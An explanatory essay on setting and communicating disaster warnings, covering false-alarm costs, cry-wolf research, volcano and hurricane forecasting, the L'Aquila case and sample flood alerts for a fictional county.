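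Warning people can still be worthwhile when about ten of every eleven warnings are false. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, so it is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 5%. An alarm means a 9% chance, which is enough to justify the precaution. Without the detector, the town loses 20 in each of 100 disasters, or 2,000. With it, the town spends 1,098 on precautions and loses 20 in the one disaster the detector misses, or 1,118 in total. The detector therefore saves the town 882.

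Accuracy, the share of days on which a detector is right, would be a bad way to choose between systems. This detector is right on 99% of days, but one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9% of them without ever warning anyone of a disaster.

How likely an alarm is to be true also depends on the base rate, which is how often the disaster happens. If it happens one day in 100, half of the same detector's alarms are true, but if it happens one day in 10,000, only 1% are. That is below the 5% threshold, so an alarm there should prompt a check, not a public warning. A company that tested its flood detector in a valley that floods every spring can't assume that its alarms will be as reliable in a valley that floods once in a generation.

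A second detector helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If the town warns only when two such detectors agree, about 91% of its warnings are true, it still catches 98 of the 100 disasters, and the total cost falls from 1,118 to about 148. But detectors can easily share a fault, as ShakeAlert's false alarm in Nevada shows.

### Fifteen days of false warnings a year

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano off New Zealand that tourists used to visit by boat. It erupted suddenly in December 2019, killing 22 people and severely injuring 25. In *Integrating Transfer Learning and Socio-Economic Value Metrics to Improve Eruption Forecasting*, Ardid, Dempsey and Cronin (2026) applied the logic of costs and losses to software that might have warned people there.

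*Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms*, an article by the researchers in Hindustan Times, describes a re-analysis of a machine-learning forecaster's performance at five volcanoes in New Zealand, Japan, Chile and Russia. The forecaster uses continuous ground vibration to estimate the chance of an eruption within 48 hours. On data not used in training, it forecast four of five eruptions at Whakaari, but a warning would also have been in force on about 15 days a year when no eruption came.

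Ardid and colleagues measured the forecasts' potential economic value, usually defined as the share of the avoidable loss that a forecast removes. In the example above, perfect foresight would cut the town's costs from 2,000 to 100, so 1,900 is avoidable. The detector removes 882 of that, or 46%. For the volcanoes, the researchers estimated the reduction at 30% to 90%, based on hypothetical disasters and reconstructions of two eruptions: Whakaari in 2019 and Mount Ontake in Japan in 2014, which killed 63 people. They found that a forecast's value depended more on missing few eruptions than on statistical accuracy, and that the best thresholds stayed within a stable range across volcanoes and cost assumptions.

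If Whakaari erupts once every two years and the forecaster catches 80% of eruptions, 15 days would mean that visitors lose roughly 40 days on the island for each eruption caught, counting the days before real eruptions. Closing the island is then worthwhile if catching an eruption prevents a loss more than 40 times the cost of a day's closure. Forty days of tour income is small compared with 22 deaths. But many eruptions happen at night or when few people are about, as several others in New Zealand did. If a tour party would be present at only one in five, the loss prevented at each of those has to be more than 200 times the cost of a day's closure. The comparison would be different at Mount Ruapehu, where closing the ski fields in high season costs far more but many more people may be in danger.

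The detection rate is also very uncertain, because four successes in five fit a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. An earlier version of the forecaster might have given 16 hours' notice in 2019, but Eos' *Can Volcano Forecasting Make Visiting Whakaari Safe Again?* cautioned that without more data and testing the model could predict too many eruptions or too few. The researchers say their modelling is not a comprehensive cost-benefit analysis of volcano monitoring.

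Some volcanoes are easier to forecast than Whakaari. At Piton de la Fournaise on the island of Réunion, an automatic system flagged 92% of 24 eruptions between 2014 and 2023, and only 14% of its alerts were not followed by an eruption, according to SciTechDaily's *A Deceptively Simple Idea Could Revolutionize Volcanic Eruption Forecasting*. That system detects magma forcing its way upwards, while the Whakaari forecaster has to anticipate sudden explosions of steam. The best false-alarm ratio anyone can achieve at Whakaari might therefore be poor by Réunion's standards.

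### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

All these calculations assume that people respond to warnings the same way however many false alarms they have had. Many forecasters fear that repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond, which they call the cry-wolf effect. American tornado warnings are a good place to test this, since about three in four were false alarms at the time of the studies below.

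In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes from 1986 onwards in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after they allowed for the storms' frequency and intensity and the length of the warning. The finding is worrying because it concerns actual deaths, but the records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

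Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what people had done. They estimated that in counties where the false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower.

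Those effects are large, but the evidence for them is weaker than one would expect from 804 interviews. The ratio was measured for whole counties, and the study covered one county per event, so it could compare at most 17 different ratios. Other differences between those counties could be responsible for the effects. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded. It is also unclear how the ratio would produce these effects, because residents had little idea what it was. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, and neither the true ratio nor residents' personal characteristics explained much of the difference in ratings. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution.

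Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. They used four online surveys of about 4,160 adults in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016. On average, people thought 39% of tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The true share of false alarms did not predict whether people had taken action, and people who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. When asked how they would react to a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of them.

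Almost everyone in this study lived with a very high ratio, and for about 30% of them it was 100%. If compliance falls mainly as the ratio climbs from, say, 30% to 70%, a survey of places near 90% would miss the drop. People also tend to describe themselves as more sensible than they are. When respondents gave reasons for having done nothing in an earlier tornado, 21% cited a previous experience that suggested they were not in danger, which could well include false alarms.

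Researchers control the false alarms in an experiment, so it can settle questions that a survey can't. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave volunteers the job of keeping a town's roads free of ice for 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so the best threshold for salting was a 20% chance of a freeze. A computerised aid advised some volunteers to salt when the chance reached 10%, and others at 20%, 30% or 40%. The last column of the table shows what a volunteer would have spent by always taking the advice.

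| Aid advises salting at | False alarms | Missed frosts | False-alarm ratio | Cost of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 53% | $70,000 |

The volunteers made worse decisions when the false-alarm ratio was very high or very low. Lowering it slightly had no significant effect on their compliance with the advice or the quality of their decisions. Adding the probability of frost to the advice improved both. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports 354 participants and a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. The volunteers were students with a few dollars at stake, so the experiment provides little evidence of how frightened people respond to a warning at night.

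The table also shows why raising the threshold is an inefficient way to win trust. Going from 20% to 40% removes 21 false alarms but lowers the false-alarm ratio by only 11 points, because it also removes nine true alarms and leaves those frosts without a warning. Misses damage trust too. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and colleagues in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered confidence in the National Weather Service.

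Together, the studies make a moderate cry-wolf effect plausible, at least in some places, but they don't show that people stop responding once most warnings are false. Tsunami warnings far outnumber damaging waves, and the volcano researchers point out that coastal communities still evacuate when the sirens sound.

### What lost compliance does to the sums

In the earlier example, everyone acted on the detector's warnings and the town saved 882. If only 60% of people act, and only they bear the cost, the saving falls to 529. The threshold stays at 5% because each person who acts still gains on average.

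The fall in compliance matters far more if the whole town pays for every alarm, for instance because officials close the roads and schools. The town still prevents only 60% of the loss, so its net saving is just 90. When compliance drops below about 55%, the warnings cost more than they save.

A false alarm may also make people less likely to act next time. If that future harm is K for each false alarm, the threshold becomes:

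p > (C + K) / (L + K)

With C at 1, L at 20 and K at 1, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%, and the detector's alarms, at 9%, no longer justify a warning. *Socio-meteorology*, a 2021 simulation of floods, gives a similar result. A fairly high threshold minimised losses even when false alarms did no immediate harm, because each one reduced the trust that would protect people in the next flood. But the simulation assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so it isn't evidence that they do.

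Making the detector stricter has a drawback, as the salting experiment showed. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 50 of the 100 disasters but cuts false alarms from 999 to 210, so the false-alarm ratio falls from 91% to 81%. If 60% of people obey the strict system, Trainor and colleagues' estimate for protective action of any kind implies that about 55% would obey the sensitive one. If only those who act bear the cost, the sensitive system still saves more, 486 against 444. But their larger estimate, for sheltering, implies that only about 48% would obey the sensitive system. Its saving would then fall to 422, slightly less than the strict system's.

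A warning service therefore has to record how many people act on its own warnings, especially after a false alarm, and adjust its threshold accordingly. It can't calculate the threshold from a national figure for the cry-wolf effect.

### Who should choose the threshold?

Economou and colleagues showed how much the threshold for issuing a warning depends on whose losses are counted. They drew up two hypothetical tables for Britain's four grades of weather warning, which run from green (no severe weather) through yellow and amber to red. One table gave a typical member of the public's losses from precautions and damage. The other gave the embarrassment a forecaster would suffer from false alarms and misses. A red warning on a day with hardly any rain counted as a loss of 25 points for the member of the public and 70 for the forecaster.

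If the day can bring only very heavy rain or almost none, a first warning is justified at a probability of about 8% under the public's table and about 36% under the forecaster's. In the full calculation, with four levels of rain, a forecaster guided by embarrassment never issued a red warning. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, had a tool whose suggested warnings were much closer to this forecaster's than to those based on the public's table. Over the winter of 2013–14, it suggested one red warning for Devon. Forecasters made the final decisions, but the tool's suggestions weren't based on any stated view of how bad a false alarm or a miss would be.

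The developer of an AI model has its own interests in where the warning threshold is set. False alarms may lead users to delete its app, and a missed flood may bring lawsuits, or few consequences in a country where the developer has no office. A developer can also choose a threshold unintentionally, because software that sorts cases into "flood" and "no flood" often uses 50%. That threshold minimises the number of errors, but it is right only if a missed flood is no worse than a false alarm.

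Even a developer with no stake in the outcome has no special knowledge of what a town should give up for safety. The people who bear the losses from a warning are often not the people it protects. With a low threshold, the owner of a riverside café might lose a dozen days' trade a year so that campers are safer. Choosing the threshold is therefore a political decision, and it should belong to a body that residents can question and replace. The developer's job is to supply calibrated probabilities and the number of hits, misses and false alarms that each possible threshold would have produced on local records.

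A warning threshold implies a dollar value for a life, though officials may resist stating it in public. Suppose evacuating 600 people costs $90,000 and would save three lives if a flood came. At a 20% chance of flooding, the evacuation would save 0.6 lives on average, so a county that declines to evacuate values each life at less than $150,000. Economou and colleagues argue that an agency is "on shaky ground" if it can't quantify the losses and open them to outside scrutiny.

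The opposite mistake is to trust the simple rule too far. If the county valued each life at $10 million, the threshold would be $90,000 / $30 million, or 0.3%. The county would then have to evacuate on many wet nights. People would crash on dark roads, and before long most would stop evacuating. The accidents belong in C and the lost compliance in K, and when lives are at stake, these two usually determine a sensible threshold. An authority should estimate them before the flood season, publish the threshold with its reasons, and review both after every warning and every missed flood.

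### What a 50% gate assumes

The American rule for phone alerts sets the same threshold, a probability above 50%, for very different disasters. Under the basic cost-loss rule, 50% is correct when the precaution costs half as much as the loss it prevents. That threshold might suit a farmer deciding whether to harvest early, but it is too high for a family that can avoid drowning by walking up a hill.

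In the example with C at 1 and L at 20, a 50% gate would block all the detector's alarms, and the town would again lose 2,000. To justify the gate, K would have to be 18, which means each false alert would have to do nearly as much future harm, through lost compliance, as the disaster itself.

K is higher for phone alerts than for radio bulletins because people may turn phone alerts off, though none of the tornado studies above measured how many do. But K would have to be implausibly large to justify a 50% threshold for a flood that could kill hundreds, and there is no reason to expect it to give the same threshold for every hazard.

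The Met Office's scheme avoids part of this problem by combining likelihood with impact. Its suggestion tool gave an amber warning for a 20–40% chance of high-impact weather, but only a yellow one for a chance above 60% of low-impact weather. The American rule would block the first warning, and would also block the second if the impact were too low to count as severe.

### Several grades instead of one alarm

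Several grades of warning let people take minor precautions early and leave major ones until the danger is more likely, whereas a single alarm makes them choose between doing everything and doing nothing. The figures in the two middle columns below come from the public's loss table in Economou and colleagues. The thresholds follow from those figures if we assume, as before, that there will be either very heavy rain or almost none.

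| Grade | Cost of precautions | Damage if heavy rain comes | Best when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 100 | Below 8% |
| Yellow | 4 | 48 | 8–31% |
| Amber | 12 | 22 | 31–59% |
| Red | 25 | 0 | Above 59% |

If red were the only warning available, the best threshold for issuing it would be a 25% chance of heavy rain. At a 15% chance, people would get no warning and lose 15 points on average, whereas a yellow warning would reduce the loss to about 11. At 40%, they would lose 25 points with a red warning and about 21 with an amber one.

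Authorities can hold a red warning until the disaster is 59% likely, because precautions taken at yellow and amber have already prevented most of the possible damage. Red warnings are then rarer and more often correct. This protects people's trust in them better than raising the threshold of a single alarm would, and it leaves fewer people without any warning.

The same reasoning supports the smaller steps available to the duty officer at 30%. Sending a patrol to the campsite takes one crew an hour and could save dozens of lives, so it is worth doing at a probability of a few per cent, while moving 600 people out of their beds requires a higher probability. At a volcano, an automatic warning could keep the next tour boat in harbour while volcanologists study the signals and decide whether to close the island for longer. The Whakaari researchers propose something close to this.

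Graded warnings take time to use, however, and people have time for one action at most when an earthquake is seconds away. People also need to know what to do at each grade. A yellow warning doesn't help if half the town takes it for an all-clear and the other half prepares to leave.

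## How should uncertainty be put to the public?

People generally make better decisions when they see the probability of a hazard as a number, and they usually trust the forecast no less, provided they can tell what the number refers to. Most of the evidence contradicts officials' common worry that admitting uncertainty will cause panic or give people an excuse to do nothing. The exception is a fairly low probability of something terrible. "20%" on its own can sound like a reason to stay put, so the warning must be equally clear about what people should do.

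### Panic is rarely the problem

Sociologists have interviewed disaster survivors since the 1950s and have seldom found the mass panic that officials fear. People who receive a warning are more likely to lose time looking for confirmation. They ring a relative, look out of the window or wait to see what the neighbours do.

Many people don't evacuate even when the warning expresses no doubt. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, although officials had warned of "certain death". It also reports that in the lowest-lying part of New York City, only a third of the people interviewed after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 had evacuated. These figures don't prove that being franker about uncertainty would have worked better.

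### L'Aquila: the harm done by calming people

By the end of March 2009, people in L'Aquila, a town of about 70,000 in central Italy, had felt small earthquakes for months. A local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was adding to their alarm with predictions based on radon gas, a method that seismologists considered unreliable. Italy's Civil Protection Department summoned its major risks commission, a panel of experts, to meet in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a phone call that investigators recorded, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

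At the meeting, the scientists said that a large earthquake was improbable but that they could not rule it out. But the public heard the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, say in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting that scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. This was wrong, since small earthquakes release only a tiny part of the energy of a large one, and a cluster of them makes a large one somewhat more likely. When the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed.

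At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Many families in the area usually spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Two tremors had shaken the town earlier that night, and relatives of some of the dead testified that the victims had stayed inside because of what officials had said.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The prosecutors replied that the charge concerned a careless assessment of the risk and the false comfort that followed. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

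Officials could have been honest about the risk without evacuating the town. Seismologists later estimated that the chance of a large earthquake had risen many times over but was still well below 1% on any given day, too low to justify moving 70,000 people. For a family in an old stone house, though, sleeping in the car after a strong tremor means only a bad night. Officials could have told people that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that leaving an old building after a tremor was a sensible precaution. By saying there was no danger, De Bernardinis discouraged an easy precaution that people already knew how to take.

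### Decisions with and without a probability

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports a test of whether ordinary people can use a probability. Students played 120 nights of a road-salting game like the one in the pair's later work on false alarms. Salting cost $1,000 and a frost on unsalted roads cost $6,000, instead of $5,000 in the later work, so salting was the better choice whenever the chance of frost was 17% or more. LeClerc describes the experiments in detail.

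All 304 volunteers saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some saw only that, while others also saw the chance of frost, either as a percentage or as a number of nights out of 100. Another group got advice on whether to salt, which the software worked out from the 17% threshold. The table shows results for the volunteers who began with the more accurate forecasts.

| What volunteers saw besides the temperature | Average loss per night compared with the best decisions | Trust in the forecast (1–5) | Failed to salt when the chance of frost was 17–23% |
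|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 65% |
| Nights out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 54% |
| Advice only | $293 | 2.21 | 51% |

Adding a percentage cut the avoidable loss by about a third and raised trust. Advice without a probability did not significantly change either. Doubling the typical forecast error made everyone's decisions worse, but less so for volunteers given probabilities.

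But the probabilities made no significant difference among volunteers who began with the inaccurate forecasts, even after the forecasts improved. A weather service with a poor record may therefore not win people back by adding probabilities.

The last column of the table matters most for disasters. When the chance of frost was only just high enough to justify salting, people who saw a percentage failed to salt more often than people who saw only the temperature. They seem to have thought a figure such as 20% was too low to spend money on. Many life-saving warnings are for events with probabilities in this range.

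In another experiment, with 178 volunteers, giving the advice together with the probability as a percentage reduced the average expected cost from $1,121 to $1,034 a night. But when the chance of frost was 17–23%, volunteers given both still failed to salt 60% of the time, about as often as those without any help. In a separate test without probabilities, explaining the reasons for the advice didn't improve trust or lower the cost of people's decisions.

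The limits of the later salting experiment apply here too. The volunteers could also learn from 120 nights of results, whereas a household may face one serious flood in a lifetime. The experiments still suggest that an authority facing a 20% or 30% chance of a deadly flood should never publish the percentage without telling people what to do, and that it may also need to send someone door to door.

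A much larger body of research supports the general finding. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies from weather, medicine and other fields in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*. In nearly all the studies that compared forecasts with and without probabilities, people given a probability made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better.

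People have trouble telling what a probability refers to. Many can't say whether a 30% chance of rain means rain over 30% of the area, for 30% of the day or on 30% of days like this one. "A 30% chance of flooding in Alder County" would be similarly unclear, since it could refer to one field or the whole county. "A 30% chance that the river will overflow its bank at the campsite before midnight" is longer but much harder to misread.

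### "Likely" means different things to different people

Many warnings use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, and people understand these words in very different ways. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries showed more than 11,000 volunteers eight sentences, in 17 languages, from reports by the UN's climate panel and asked what probability each one conveyed. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but the vast majority of readers took it to mean around 70%. Readers generally interpreted the panel's terms as closer to 50% than it intended, so they also overestimated the probability meant by "very unlikely". Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

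People also interpret the same words differently depending on the hazard. Ripberger and colleagues explain that someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% may take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. People also tend to think an event is more likely near the end of a forecast period than near its beginning. "Flooding by midnight" could therefore lead residents to think they have until nearly midnight, even though the water might arrive at nine. A warning should give the earliest likely time as well as the latest.

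In their review, Ripberger and colleagues advise putting a number next to any word for probability, or giving the number alone or first where understanding matters most. They prefer percentages to fractions and warn against vague phrases such as "there is a chance". If no number is available, "a low chance" or "a high chance" is better. They rate the studies of words as weaker on average than the studies of whether people can use probabilities, so the evidence for including a number is stronger than the evidence for any particular wording.

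### Does candour cost trust?

An agency might accept that numbers help people decide but still fear that admitting uncertainty will make it look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In one study, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a numerical range, and some saw it with a sentence stating that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the text averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

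The four online experiments had similar results. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure and had no clear effect on trust in its source, while the vague sentence reduced both more. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make people think the figure was less certain either. In the remaining experiment, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw the rate of 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

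All these texts were about present or past facts, and none included a request to leave home. The road-salting game is closer to a warning because it used forecasts, and in that game giving probabilities raised trust. Together, the experiments give an agency little reason to withhold numbers and good reason to avoid general disclaimers such as "forecasts are always uncertain", which don't tell people how large the uncertainty is. Ripberger and colleagues also found that such disclaimers can undermine trust.

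### The hurricane cone

Maps can mislead people even when they are accurate. The best-known example is the forecast cone that the US National Hurricane Center has published since 2002. It replaced a single line, which had encouraged people on either side of it to think they were safe.

According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters draw the cone by placing a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre and joining the circles. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors over the past five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius grows from 25 nautical miles (46 km) 12 hours ahead to 200 nautical miles (370 km) five days ahead. The storm's centre should therefore fall outside the cone about a third of the time. The cone also doesn't show how far the wind, rain or storm surge will reach.

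Many people misread the hurricane forecast cone. Scotney Evans led a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half thought the cone showed every possible path (Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*). Better-educated people were more likely to misread some parts of it. In 2022, Hurricane Ian came ashore near Fort Myers less than 36 hours after the central forecast had pointed towards Tampa Bay. The landfall was near the cone's right-hand edge, and the storm surge caused major flooding well outside the cone. Ian killed at least 161 people, but nobody knows how many of them had relied on the cone.

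The cone also narrows as a storm approaches, which can make the danger seem to recede. *The Hurricane Cone of Confusion* points out that a town can appear to move out of the cone while the forecast track shifts towards the town. Suppose a storm is five days away and forecasters expect it to pass 150 nautical miles from a town. The town is inside the cone, because the five-day circle has a radius of 200 nautical miles. Two days later, they expect the storm to pass only 100 nautical miles away, but the three-day circle has a radius of 95, so the town is now outside the cone even though the storm is likely to come closer.

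A much wider cone would correct some of these mistakes, but more people would be inside it year after year without any damage. Showing individual tracks can also mislead people. Scientific American's *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast* describes a 2019 study in which people expected more damage at a place when a forecast track crossed it than when none did. Residents between two tracks could therefore feel safer, even though the gap doesn't indicate a lower risk.

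In 2024 the National Hurricane Center tested a new version of its forecast cone because the old one risked playing down a storm's impact, according to Axios' *The National Hurricane Center's new, experimental forecast cone* (2024). In 2026 the standard graphic began to show watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast. Hatching marks places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning, so that people there don't take the lesser warning to mean that a hurricane will miss them.

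The Center is also testing a cone that contains 90% of possible positions instead of two-thirds. Forecasters get a storm's timing wrong by more than its direction, especially four or five days ahead, but a circle treats both errors alike. By measuring them separately, the Center found that it could reach 90% mainly by making the cone longer, with little extra width. Henson quotes Gina Eosco, an official who has studied forecast graphics, as saying that people see the cone as an area of concern. The new cone suits that use better because it leaves out fewer of the likely positions. It still shows only where the storm's centre might go, so people also need a separate map of the storm surge.

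A flood model may draw the edge of the water between two neighbouring houses, even though its error is wider than the street. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a technical report from a group that ITU set up with WMO and the UN Environment Programme, advises developers to make sure that AI-based hazard maps show their uncertainty accurately. A public warning is safer if it names whole streets and includes the homes on both sides of the mapped line.

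### What a short warning must contain

Jeannette Sutton, who studies emergency messages at the University at Albany, tells officials to include five things in a warning: the source, the hazard and its possible effects, the location, the timing, and what people should do. The list goes back to a 1990 review of warning research by Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen. Sutton and colleagues have since written a "warning lexicon" that gives officials ready wording for dozens of hazards, and FEMA has built a message-writing tool around it.

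If a warning leaves out any of the five, people have to look it up before they act. The Los Angeles evacuation warning didn't include a location, the first alert in Valencia had no instruction to go upstairs, and the fictional county's 89-character flood alert had no room for the sender's name.

Officials can easily forget to say what a hazard can do because they already know it. The phrase "flash flood warning" only gives the type of hazard. Adding "fast water can sweep away cars on Bridge Street" gives people a reason not to drive there. The warning should also give the sending agency's full name, since many residents won't recognise its initials.

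In much of this research, volunteers read an invented alert and say how well they understand it, whether they believe it and what they would do. Such studies are more useful for finding confusing messages than for predicting how many people will evacuate. Still, the five items are easy to include, and leaving one out does obvious harm.

Mileti and Sorensen also advised officials to sound certain. Officials can do this and still give a probability if they are certain about the action. An official may not know whether the river will flood but can be sure that campers should leave by seven. "The river may flood tonight. Leave by 7 PM" is honest and firm. "The river will flood tonight" overstates what the official knows, and "you may wish to consider leaving" makes the advice sound as doubtful as the forecast.

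### One forecast in three versions

Suppose that at 3 p.m. on a Thursday the county's flood model gives a 30% chance that the river will top its bank by midnight. The forecaster, the emergency manager and the residents need the same probability for the same event, but different details, because they have different decisions to make. The forecaster has to judge whether the figure is sound:

> As of 15:00 on Thursday, the probability that the bridge gauge will exceed bank top (4.2 m) before 24:00 is 30% (15 of 50 runs; sampling range 19–44%). The earliest likely time is 21:00. Both gauges are reporting and rising. The main uncertainty is the rain band. The probability is about 70% if the band stalls over the upper valley (a one in three chance) and about 10% if it keeps moving east. The next run is at 18:00.

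The 30% total is the sum of the two cases for the rain band, a third of 70% plus two-thirds of 10%. Knowing both cases also gives the forecaster a reason to watch the radar, because the probability will soon be much higher or lower.

The emergency manager has to decide what to do and by when. Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues, in *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support*, recommend that a probability graphic also state the possible impacts and give preventive guidance, and the same applies to a written briefing:

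> There is a 30% chance that the river will top its bank by midnight, and the earliest likely time is 9 p.m. If it does, the water could be up to 1 metre deep at the campsite (140 people) and 30 cm deep in lower Mill Street (60 homes). Source confidence is high because two independent gauges agree. The recommended actions now are to clear the campsite by 7 p.m. and open the high school. Evacuating lower Mill Street takes two hours, so a decision on whether to do it is needed by 7 p.m. A new forecast is due at 6 p.m.

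The residents need to know whether the message is for them and what to do next:

> Alder County Emergency Management, Thursday 3 PM. There is a 30% chance that the river will flood the campsite and lower Mill St between 9 PM and midnight. Water at the campsite could be waist-deep. Campers: leave by 7 PM for the high school. Mill St: move your car uphill now and pack medicines in case you have to leave. Next update: 6:15 PM.

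This message has 335 characters and would fit in an American phone alert. But a 30% chance is too low for one, so the county has to text the people who have signed up and send a patrol to the campsite.

Campers and householders get different instructions at the same probability because they face different risks. Deep water could trap people in tents, and they would lose one evening by leaving. In Mill Street the water would be shallow, so moving cars and packing is enough for now. Giving a definite instruction with the number also makes people less likely to hear 30% as "probably nothing", although the road-salting results suggest that some still will.

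The residents' version leaves out the range of 19–44% because nobody in Mill Street would act differently at 19% than at 44%. But if a problem with the data affects what people should do, the message should explain the problem in plain words and tell them what to do. If the upstream gauge had failed, the county could write: "One river gauge is not working, so we may have less notice than usual. Campers: leave now."

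### An update and a cancellation

By 6 p.m. the rain band has stalled, and the model puts the chance of flooding at 70%. The county can now mark the event as Likely and send an alert to every compatible phone in the area:

> Alder County Emergency Management, Thursday 6:15 PM. UPDATE: The chance of flooding at the campsite and lower Mill St has risen from 30% to 70% because heavy rain has stalled upstream. Water could arrive from 9 PM. Leave both areas now and go to the high school. Stay off Bridge St. Next update: 8 PM.

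The message gives the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change, so residents can see that the weather changed and the county didn't make a mistake in the afternoon. The direction of the change also affects how people react. Ripberger and colleagues report that a "moderate" risk causes more worry if forecasters have raised it from "low" than if they have lowered it from "high". When a risk falls but is still dangerous, the update should therefore repeat the instruction prominently.

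When a forecast changes, the county should send the new figure and explain it, even if officials worry about seeming inconsistent. Burgeno, who studied how people use a series of changing snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools, points out that putting consistency first can make forecasts less accurate. That can also reduce trust, since volunteers in the road-salting game trusted the forecasts less when the errors were larger.

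In this example, the river stays within its banks. After the forecaster has checked both gauges, an official approves the cancellation:

> Alder County Emergency Management, Friday 12:30 AM. The flood warning is over. You can go home. The river peaked at 11 PM, 20 cm below the top of the bank, and is falling. The rain moved away earlier than forecast. We asked you to leave because the chance of flooding was 70%, and we would do the same again.

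Residents who saw the 70% can recognise this as one of the three nights in ten when the river doesn't flood. If the county had told them the river would flood, they would have good reason to think the county had been wrong, and some might be slower to leave next time. The cancellation should reach everyone who got the evacuation message, through the same channels.

### Where the evidence is thin

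Most of the research comes from rich countries, and much of it studies English-speaking students. The people it leaves out are often the hardest to reach in a disaster. Ripberger and colleagues found fewer studies of how different groups understand probabilities than of any other main topic in their review.

Language is one gap in the evidence. Budescu's results held across 17 languages, but his volunteers read sentences about climate change and had no decision to make. ITU reports that UNESCO collected feedback on a disaster chatbot from 150 people during a pilot in Rwanda and found problems with village dialects. None of the 27 projects in ITU's report showed how AI could help send warnings or guide people's response, although one translates warnings into indigenous languages. ITU advises forecasters to adapt information about uncertainty to the audience and to involve that audience in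 the design, but it doesn't give a tested way to express "30%" to people who rarely use percentages.

The evidence is somewhat better for people who find numbers difficult. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) investigated whether probability forecasts benefit everyone equally. In a 2018 article, she and Susan Joslyn reported that all but those with extremely low numerical skills made better decisions, again about salting roads, when given a probability, and that no group did worse. According to Ripberger and colleagues, less numerate people rely more on the story around a risk, such as how a similar event turned out. A line such as "in 2019 the water reached the campsite showers" might help them more than a more precise probability, as long as officials don't use the worst flood on record to illustrate an ordinary one.

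People who distrust the state are the hardest to convince. When van der Bles and colleagues tested migration statistics on a national sample in Britain, people with negative views of immigration trusted the figures and the officials behind them less, however the text presented the uncertainty. Openness about uncertainty neither made them more suspicious nor won them over. Someone who fears that police at the shelter will ask for papers has a reason to stay at home, and rewording the warning will not remove it. The authority would have to promise that nobody will check papers there, keep the promise, and ask people the community already trusts to pass the warning on.

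A county can test its own messages without waiting for better research. Before the flood season, it could show a draft to 20 people from the campsite and the streets by the river, including some who speak little English, and ask each what they would do and by what time. If several think "by midnight" means they can finish dinner first, the county can still change the wording.

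## Can a language model write, translate or decide on an alert?

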